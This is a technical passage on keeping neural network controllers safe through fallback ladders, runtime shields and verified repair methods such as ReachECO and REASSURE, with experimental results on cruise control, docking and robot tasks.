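Looking one step ahead was enough for the agent to find a way round, and it took 1.062 times as many steps as the shortest safe route. Looking two steps ahead lowered this ratio to 1.046 but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

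Stopping was the better choice in a second grid, where a gate was closed at first and opened at the third step. The agent that stopped waited for the gate and took the shortest possible time, while the predictive shield took about 6% longer. If the gate had stayed closed much longer, going round would have been faster. Whether to wait or go round depends on how long the obstruction will last, which a fixed fallback doesn't take into account. These grids had at most 49 cells, and the method assumes that someone has already supplied a safe fallback.

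Zhong and colleagues, who work for a Chinese robotics company, propose a ladder of fallbacks for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A neural policy and other planners suggest several actions, and a set of fixed checks removes the unsafe ones. One check requires that the robot could still brake safely after the action, as in the car's switching condition. If no action passes, the robot works through these steps until one succeeds:

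1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Retrace its path to the last place where it had a permitted action.
3. Plan again, with more candidate actions over a shorter time.
4. Ask a person to take control.

The design was tested on simulated robot-arm tasks, with 600 episodes per setup. The setup in the last row adds a neural network that ranks the actions the checks permit.

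| Setup | Task completed | Collision | Stuck | Used fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Policy with checks | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Policy with checks and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The checks prevented most collisions but left the robot stuck more often. Ranking the permitted actions nearly halved the number of episodes in which the robot got stuck. The ranking could not reduce safety, because it only chooses among actions that have already passed the checks. The remaining 3% of collisions show that the checks don't guarantee physical safety. The checks cover only hazards that the robot's model includes and its sensors detect.

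Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a robot reaches each of the ladder's four steps, although their own results combine them into one figure. Separate figures matter because asking a person for help works only if someone is free to answer.

Remote staff can fall behind when too many driverless vehicles request help at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests arrived so quickly that some cars were left waiting.

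A low average rate of handovers would not have predicted this, because the power cut affected all the cars at once. If staff can answer 120 requests an hour and 150 arrive, the queue grows by 30 every hour. An operator therefore needs to know the peak number of simultaneous requests as well as the average.

With that qualification, the objection about constant stopping justifies measuring handovers but not giving up on backups. Developers can also reduce handovers by using a stronger backup, as the car's braking distances show, or a larger invariant, since both let the policy keep control for longer. When Zhu and colleagues allowed more complex formulas for the pendulum's invariant, interventions fell from 40,542 to 30,787, while the extra running time rose only from 7.8% to 8.8%. For the self-driving car, the same change reduced interventions by only 4% and raised the extra running time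 from 7% to 27%.

A better backup can prevent only unnecessary handovers, because the others result from the policy's own mistakes. On the oscillator task, Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of the interventions had prevented an action that was actually unsafe. In the platoon of eight cars, every intervention happened in a state that was unsafe for the network. The backup would correct one action, the network would immediately output another unsafe one, and this continued until the cars reached a state that the network could handle.

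## Repairing the policy

A backup controller leaves the faulty policy unchanged, so it may have to correct the same mistakes repeatedly, as it did in the platoon of eight cars. A successful repair changes the policy itself so that those corrections are unnecessary.

A repair has to remove the violation. It should also change as little else as possible, because the developer has already trained and tested the rest of the policy's behaviour. Ideally, the developer can prove that the repair does both.

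These aims can conflict even in the toy network. Its output, y = a − 2b, rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0, so it breaks the rule y ≤ 0.4 in the middle of the input range. Cutting the weight on a from 1 to 0.8 lowers the peak to exactly 0.4, so the rule holds for every input. But it also lowers the output at x = 1 from 0 to −0.2. If a second rule required y ≥ 0, the repaired network would break it for every x above 5/6, although the original network satisfied it.

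A local patch avoids this problem. Adding one more unit gives

new output = y − ReLU(y − 0.4)

This caps the output at 0.4 and leaves every output that was already within the limit unchanged.

### Changing the weights

An ordinary verifier holds the weights fixed and searches for a bad input. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead hold the bad input fixed and search for the smallest change to the weights that corrects the output.

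Changing several layers at once is difficult because the unknown weight changes multiply each other, so the method changes only one layer. For a given input, the values entering that layer are constant, and the rest of the network can be treated as a smaller network whose inputs are the weight changes. A verifier can then determine whether any change of at most δ corrects the output, and repeating this with different values of δ narrows down the size of the smallest change that does. If the developer changes only the last layer and measures the repair by its largest change to any one weight, the problem becomes a linear program. A follow-up paper, *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), deals with changes to several layers.

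In the toy network, the worst input is x = 0.5, where a = 0.5 and b = 0. If w is the weight on a, the rule requires 0.5w ≤ 0.4, so w can be at most 0.8. Changing the weight on b has no effect at that input. Cutting w to 0.8 is therefore the smallest possible change to the output weights, but it changes the output at every input except zero.

Goldberger and colleagues saw the same effect in a network that reads handwritten digits. They had trained it to give odd labels to 100 special images, which a vendor could use to prove ownership. They then adjusted the last layer to change the label of one of these images. When they kept the largest change to any single weight as small as possible, accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 97% to 87% on average. When they minimised the total change instead, accuracy averaged 94% but fell to 56% in the worst case. In another experiment, a change aimed at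 five of the special images altered the labels of 80.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) makes repair easier by using two copies of the network. In an ordinary ReLU network, each weight affects both which units are active and what the active units compute. With two copies, the first determines which units are active, and the second computes the output with those units. If the repair changes only one layer of the second copy, the output depends linearly on the changes, so a linear program can find the smallest repair or prove that no change to that layer will work.

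Their method can also repair a region that contains infinitely many inputs. In each part of the region where the network follows a single linear formula, checking the corners of that part is enough. In the toy network, the corners are x = 0, 0.5 and 1, so a repair that works at all three points works everywhere in the region.

One test of this repair method used an ACAS Xu network that sometimes gave forbidden turning advice. The repair provably corrected the network on ten flat slices through its five-dimensional input space. It also kept the advice correct on all 5,466 test inputs where the original network had been right. Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on corrected examples, introduced errors on 650 of those inputs.

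Outside the slices, another 5,466 inputs had violated the rule. The provable repair corrected 5,176 of them and fine-tuning corrected 5,250. Fine-tuning generalised slightly better but created many new errors. The provable repair left 290 known violations because its guarantee covered only the slices. For a network of this size, the tool could compute the linear regions in at most two dimensions, while the rule covers five.

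A repair method that is fast for every network is unlikely to exist. Repair requires finding weights for which no input breaks the rule, whereas a verifier only checks the weights it is given. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* places the problem of deciding whether such weights exist, when they are restricted to a finite grid, in a complexity class called Σ₂ᵖ. That class contains NP, and researchers believe it is larger. The paper conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in the class but doesn't prove it.

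### Adding a patch

REASSURE, the method in Fu and Li's *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), adds a small patch network and leaves the original weights unchanged. It first finds the linear region around a bad input, then uses a linear program to find the smallest correction p(x) that makes the whole region obey the rule.

A second small network, g(x), restricts the correction to that region. It outputs 1 inside the region and drops to 0 just outside it. In their worked example, the repaired network is

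f(x) + ReLU(p(x) + g(x) − 1) − ReLU(−p(x) + g(x) − 1)

where f is the original network. Inside the region, the two added terms combine to give p(x). Where g is 0, both terms are zero as long as p stays between −1 and 1. The designer can make the transition band between the two as thin as necessary but can't remove it, because the output of a ReLU network cannot jump. Fu and Li prove that the patch never makes a neighbouring region break the rule if it obeyed the rule before.

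REASSURE always finds a patch for a given bad input, but the patch can change correct outputs in the same linear region. The toy network has only two linear regions and both contain violations, so REASSURE would change nearly every output, by up to 0.1, whereas the cap changes only the bad ones. Larger networks usually have many more regions, so each patch affects a smaller share of the inputs.

### Verify, fix and verify again

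A verifier often gives a developer just one counterexample. The developer usually corrects the network on that input and runs the verifier again. If it finds another counterexample, the developer corrects the network on all the counterexamples found so far. This repeats until the verifier finds no more, at which point the network obeys the rule.

Goldberger and colleagues tried this on an ACAS Xu network and stopped after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third modification. The counterexamples were far apart, which suggests that the network had more than one small flaw.

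Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, examined whether the loop is certain to end. Their results depend on the model and on which counterexample the verifier returns:

| Model | Counterexample | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, bounded inputs | Worst one | Yes |
| Single ReLU unit, bounded inputs | Worst one | Yes |
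| Neural network, bounded inputs | Worst one | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | Worst one | No |
| Even a linear model with bounded inputs | Any one | No |

For a linear model, the worst violation always lies at one of the finitely many corners of the permitted inputs, so the loop eventually runs out of new counterexamples. For a neural network, the worst violation can lie anywhere in the permitted inputs and can move after each correction, so this argument doesn't show that the loop ends.

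The toy network shows that the repair loop may never end if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples. Suppose the developer adjusts only w, and the verifier first returns x = 0.45. The smallest correction lowers w to about 0.889. The next counterexample, 0.48, lowers w to about 0.833, and then 0.49 lowers it to about 0.816. If the counterexamples keep approaching 0.5 without reaching it, w approaches 0.8 but never reaches it. If the verifier had first returned the worst input, x = 0.5, the repair would have taken one round.

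In practice, this problem seems to be rare. Boetius and colleagues repaired several kinds of networks, including ACAS Xu, with verifiers that stop at the first counterexample. On the larger networks, this was usually faster than looking for the worst one. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of repair rounds, but finding them took more time than the fewer rounds saved.

### Repairing behaviour over many steps

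All these methods require specifying which outputs are correct. That is easy for the Turtlebot's collision rule but harder for the car, because its mistake may come seconds before the crash and the methods don't model what happens in between.

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) extends the loop to whole runs. Here, a counterexample is a starting state from which the policy eventually fails. Simulating a full run after every small change to the policy would take too long, so Boetius and Leue train a second network, called a safety critic, to predict the lowest safety margin along the run. A negative value is a prediction of failure.

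The critic can be wrong, so the method repairs it too. Each round first adjusts the critic until it rates the known counterexamples as unsafe, then adjusts the policy until the critic rates those starting states as safe. The method then checks the result against the actual runs and repeats the round if necessary. This loop could continue forever if the policy returned to an earlier unsafe version that the updated critic no longer rated as unsafe. To prevent this, the paper suggests keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data. The paper is a proposal without experiments, so nobody can yet say how well the method works.

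Developers can also continue training the whole policy with a reward for safety, or include verification in the original training. Kresse and colleagues describe Trainify, a 2022 system that divides the state space into cells, trains a controller with one action per cell, and checks it. If the check fails, Trainify divides the space more finely and trains again. Other methods add the verifier's computed sets to the training objective, so that the finished policy is easier to prove safe. These approaches can change the policy's action in any state, so the developer has to test its performance again.

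### How ReachECO works

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, makes local changes but accounts for the whole run. ECO stands for "engineering change order", a small modification to a finished circuit.

ReachECO works with controllers that assign one fixed action to each of a finite number of box-shaped cells. Kresse and colleagues use differentiable weightless controllers, which train much like neural networks but run as circuits of small lookup tables. The verifier can look up the exact action for each cell instead of estimating a network's outputs.

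The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with boxes that contain all the starting states. For each box, look up the controller's action and compute a set that contains every state the system could pass through before the next decision.
2. If the action might lead to an unsafe state or a known part of the losing set, try other actions from the same box.
3. If none of them works, go back one step and search for actions that keep the system safe for two steps. If that fails, go back another step and search for three safe steps, and so on.
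4. Record all the safe continuations found. Then choose one action for each cell so that the controller follows a safe continuation from every place where it had failed.
5. Change the controller and resume the forward calculation from the earliest step that the change could affect.

Suppose the car starts 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and its policy keeps that speed for two seconds before braking. The forward calculation puts the car at 40 metres and then 20 metres, both at 20 m/s, and then at 2.5 metres at 15 m/s. Neither action prevents a crash from there, so ReachECO goes back to 20 metres, where neither action keeps the car safe for two more steps.

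At 40 metres, braking works for three steps. It takes the car to 22.5 metres at 15 m/s, then 10 metres at 10 m/s, and then 2.5 metres at 5 m/s. ReachECO changes the policy to brake at 40, 22.5 and 10 metres and continues the forward calculation. If the policy would keep its speed at 2.5 metres, ReachECO finds that failure next and changes the action there too.

During the search, ReachECO also identifies parts of the losing set. If every available action from a box leads into states already identified as losing, it adds the box to the set. Later searches can then reject actions that lead to that box without simulating the crash again.

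Step 4 is necessary because separate corrections can conflict. For example, some states in a cell may require steering left and others right, but the controller can take only one action per cell. In that case, ReachECO looks for an earlier action that keeps the vehicle from entering the cell in a dangerous position. When several combinations of actions work, it chooses one close to the original policy.

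The finished repair is a small circuit that detects the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. In all other cells the correction is zero, so the output stays the same. The repair circuit runs alongside the original and adds no delay.

### What the theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove three results about ReachECO. The first is soundness. If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, no run from the starting states reaches an unsafe state within the certified number of steps. If a round of the forward calculation adds no new states, the guarantee has no time limit.

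The second result is that ReachECO always terminates, either with a certified controller or with the answer "unknown". Each failure produces a requirement that the current controller doesn't meet, which rules that controller out. Because there are finitely many cells and actions, there are finitely many controllers to rule out. There are infinitely many neural networks with continuous weights, so Boetius and colleagues could not use a similar argument.

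The theorem guarantees that ReachECO terminates, but it sets no useful limit on how long that takes. In the cruise control experiment below, the controller has 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells. If each cell can keep its original action or take one of 11 others, the number of possible controllers has more than 7,000 digits. In practice, ReachECO needs to examine only a tiny fraction of them.

The third result is relative completeness. ReachECO finds a certified repair if some controller with the same cells passes the verifier's checks and the search considers the actions that controller would take. It can still miss a controller that is actually safe, because the verifier's sets may include states that the system never reaches. The theorem also assumes that the program in step 4 finds a workable combination whenever one exists, however long that takes.

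### Cruise control

The main experiment resembles the example of the car and the wall, except that the obstacle is another vehicle moving at constant speed. The controller receives the distance and relative speed and sets an acceleration every tenth of a second. The simulated car can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times as hard as a real car, so the results don't apply directly to real traffic.

Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which crashed in 12% to 33% of sampled runs. ReachECO repaired and certified all five, and none crashed in 1,000 further runs each. The certificates have no time limit, and they cover about 96% of the safe states in which the car is approaching the other vehicle from up to 100 metres away.

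Almost all of the rise in average reward, from 2,434 to 3,861, seems to come from eliminating crashes, so it doesn't show that the controllers drive better in other respects. A crash carries a 2,000-point penalty, and the original controllers crashed in about 25% of runs on average. If a crashed run scores roughly −2,000 and other runs score about 3,900, the average would be about 2,425, close to the original 2,434.

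The table compares ReachECO with other repair methods. In the first four rows, the method received the exact losing set. In the last two, it received only the unsafe states.

| Method | Certified | Time | States with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on corrected actions, same controllers | yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Fine-tuning on corrected actions, ReLU network | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
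| REASSURE patch, ReLU network | not checked | 88 s | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, unsafe states only | yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| STLGym fine-tuning, ReLU network, unsafe states only | no | 47 s | 41.4% |

Fine-tuning produced certified controllers when given the losing set, so local repair is not the only method that can succeed, but fine-tuning changed the policy much more. The REASSURE patch changed the fewest actions, but the verifier couldn't handle the patched network, and that network was safer than the five controllers even before the patch.

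STLGym continues reinforcement learning with a reward based on the smallest distance so far. None of its five training runs produced a policy that avoided every collision in tests from difficult starting states. This comparison favours ReachECO somewhat, because STLGym had to repair a different kind of network.

In the fifth row, ReachECO also had the advantage of searching only full braking, which is always the right escape in this task. When the search covered 11 possible accelerations, with starting distances of up to 30 metres, it took 163 seconds if ReachECO didn't learn the losing set, 29 seconds if it did, and 3 seconds if it received the exact set in advance. From 100 metres, it would have had to look at least 11 steps ahead, which made searching all 11 accelerations impractical. ReachECO is therefore much more useful to a deployer who already knows a good emergency manoeuvre.

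### Docking and steering

In a second task, Docking2D, a spacecraft must approach a docking point without exceeding a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. No entrant in a 2025 verification competition could certify a controller for the full set of starting states. Kresse and colleagues used a larger set and certified three controllers all the way to docking, which took more than 850 steps. Each repair and proof took between 15 minutes and just over an hour.

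One controller needed no changes. Another had never failed in tests but needed changes in five cells before the proof succeeded. The third broke the speed limit in 24% of sampled runs from the starting region, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells. That is less than 0.001% of all cells, but the patch nearly doubled the circuit's size. Here too, the search used a hint, a simple backup controller that steers towards the dock at a safe speed.

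The third task, Car2D, requires a car to steer past two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO produced a certified controller in 42 seconds by changing the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells.

Some of the changed cells hardly ever appeared in the sampled runs. The controller may have had a rare fault there, since 1,000 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Or the car may never reach those states, and the verifier included them only because its sets were too large. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. In the second case, the repair made the controller easier to certify but no safer.

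### Applying it to other policies

A deployer with an ordinary neural policy would have to train a new controller before using ReachECO, because the implementation needs a controller with a finite number of cells. The new controller might perform worse. In the cruise control task, the ReLU network crashed in 12.7% of sampled runs before repair, about half the average rate of the five weightless controllers. But Kresse and colleagues cite earlier work in which weightless controllers matched ordinary networks on difficult tasks, including control of a simulated humanoid.

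The experiments also involved only two to four state variables. Dividing each of four variables into 162 intervals, as in the docking task, gives about 690 million cells. With six variables, the same division would give 18 trillion. ReachECO visits only the cells its forward calculation reaches, but Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge.

The method also depends on an accurate model of the dynamics, as shields do. Kresse and colleagues describe their repaired policy as closely related to a shield built into the controller. The repaired policy needs no separate safety calculation at runtime, but it can't respond to obstacles missing from the original model.

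### Obstacles that appear after deployment

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) address new obstacles in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*. They start with a policy that already has a barrier certificate, the kind of function Zhu and colleagues used to prove their backup programs safe.

A new obstacle can invalidate the certificate. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle, with a margin, and keep the old policy and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, they first try to repair only the certificate, since the old policy may already avoid the obstacle. If that fails, they adjust the policy and the certificate together. As a last resort, they retrain both inside the box. They also check the states where the system enters or leaves the box, because certificates that are valid separately may be inconsistent there.

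In tests on four tasks with five new obstacles, the method succeeded in every case and took tens of seconds on average. Complete retraining failed in most cases. Where it succeeded, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward than the originals.

The method suits machines that return to the same places, such as inspection robots and mining vehicles, because one repair can serve many later trips. It is less useful when an obstacle suddenly appears in front of a moving vehicle. A car at 20 m/s travels 200 metres in ten seconds, so it would need a shield or a backup controller to keep it safe until the repair finished.

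### When repair fails

A deployer may also get no repaired policy. If ReachECO returns "unknown", the original policy still fails verification, and the deployer still lacks a safe action for the states where it fails.

The right response depends on the cause. If the car's starting states include 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, no repair can help, so the deployer has to exclude that state, for example by limiting the car's speed. If the cells are too large or the verifier's sets are too loose, smaller cells or tighter bounds may produce a certificate. The search may also have left out the action that would have worked.

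The losing set ReachECO has learned can help distinguish these cases. If it contains a starting state, none of the actions in the search could have kept the system safe from there. If it contains no starting state, the deployer can't yet tell whether the policy can't be repaired or the search was too limited.
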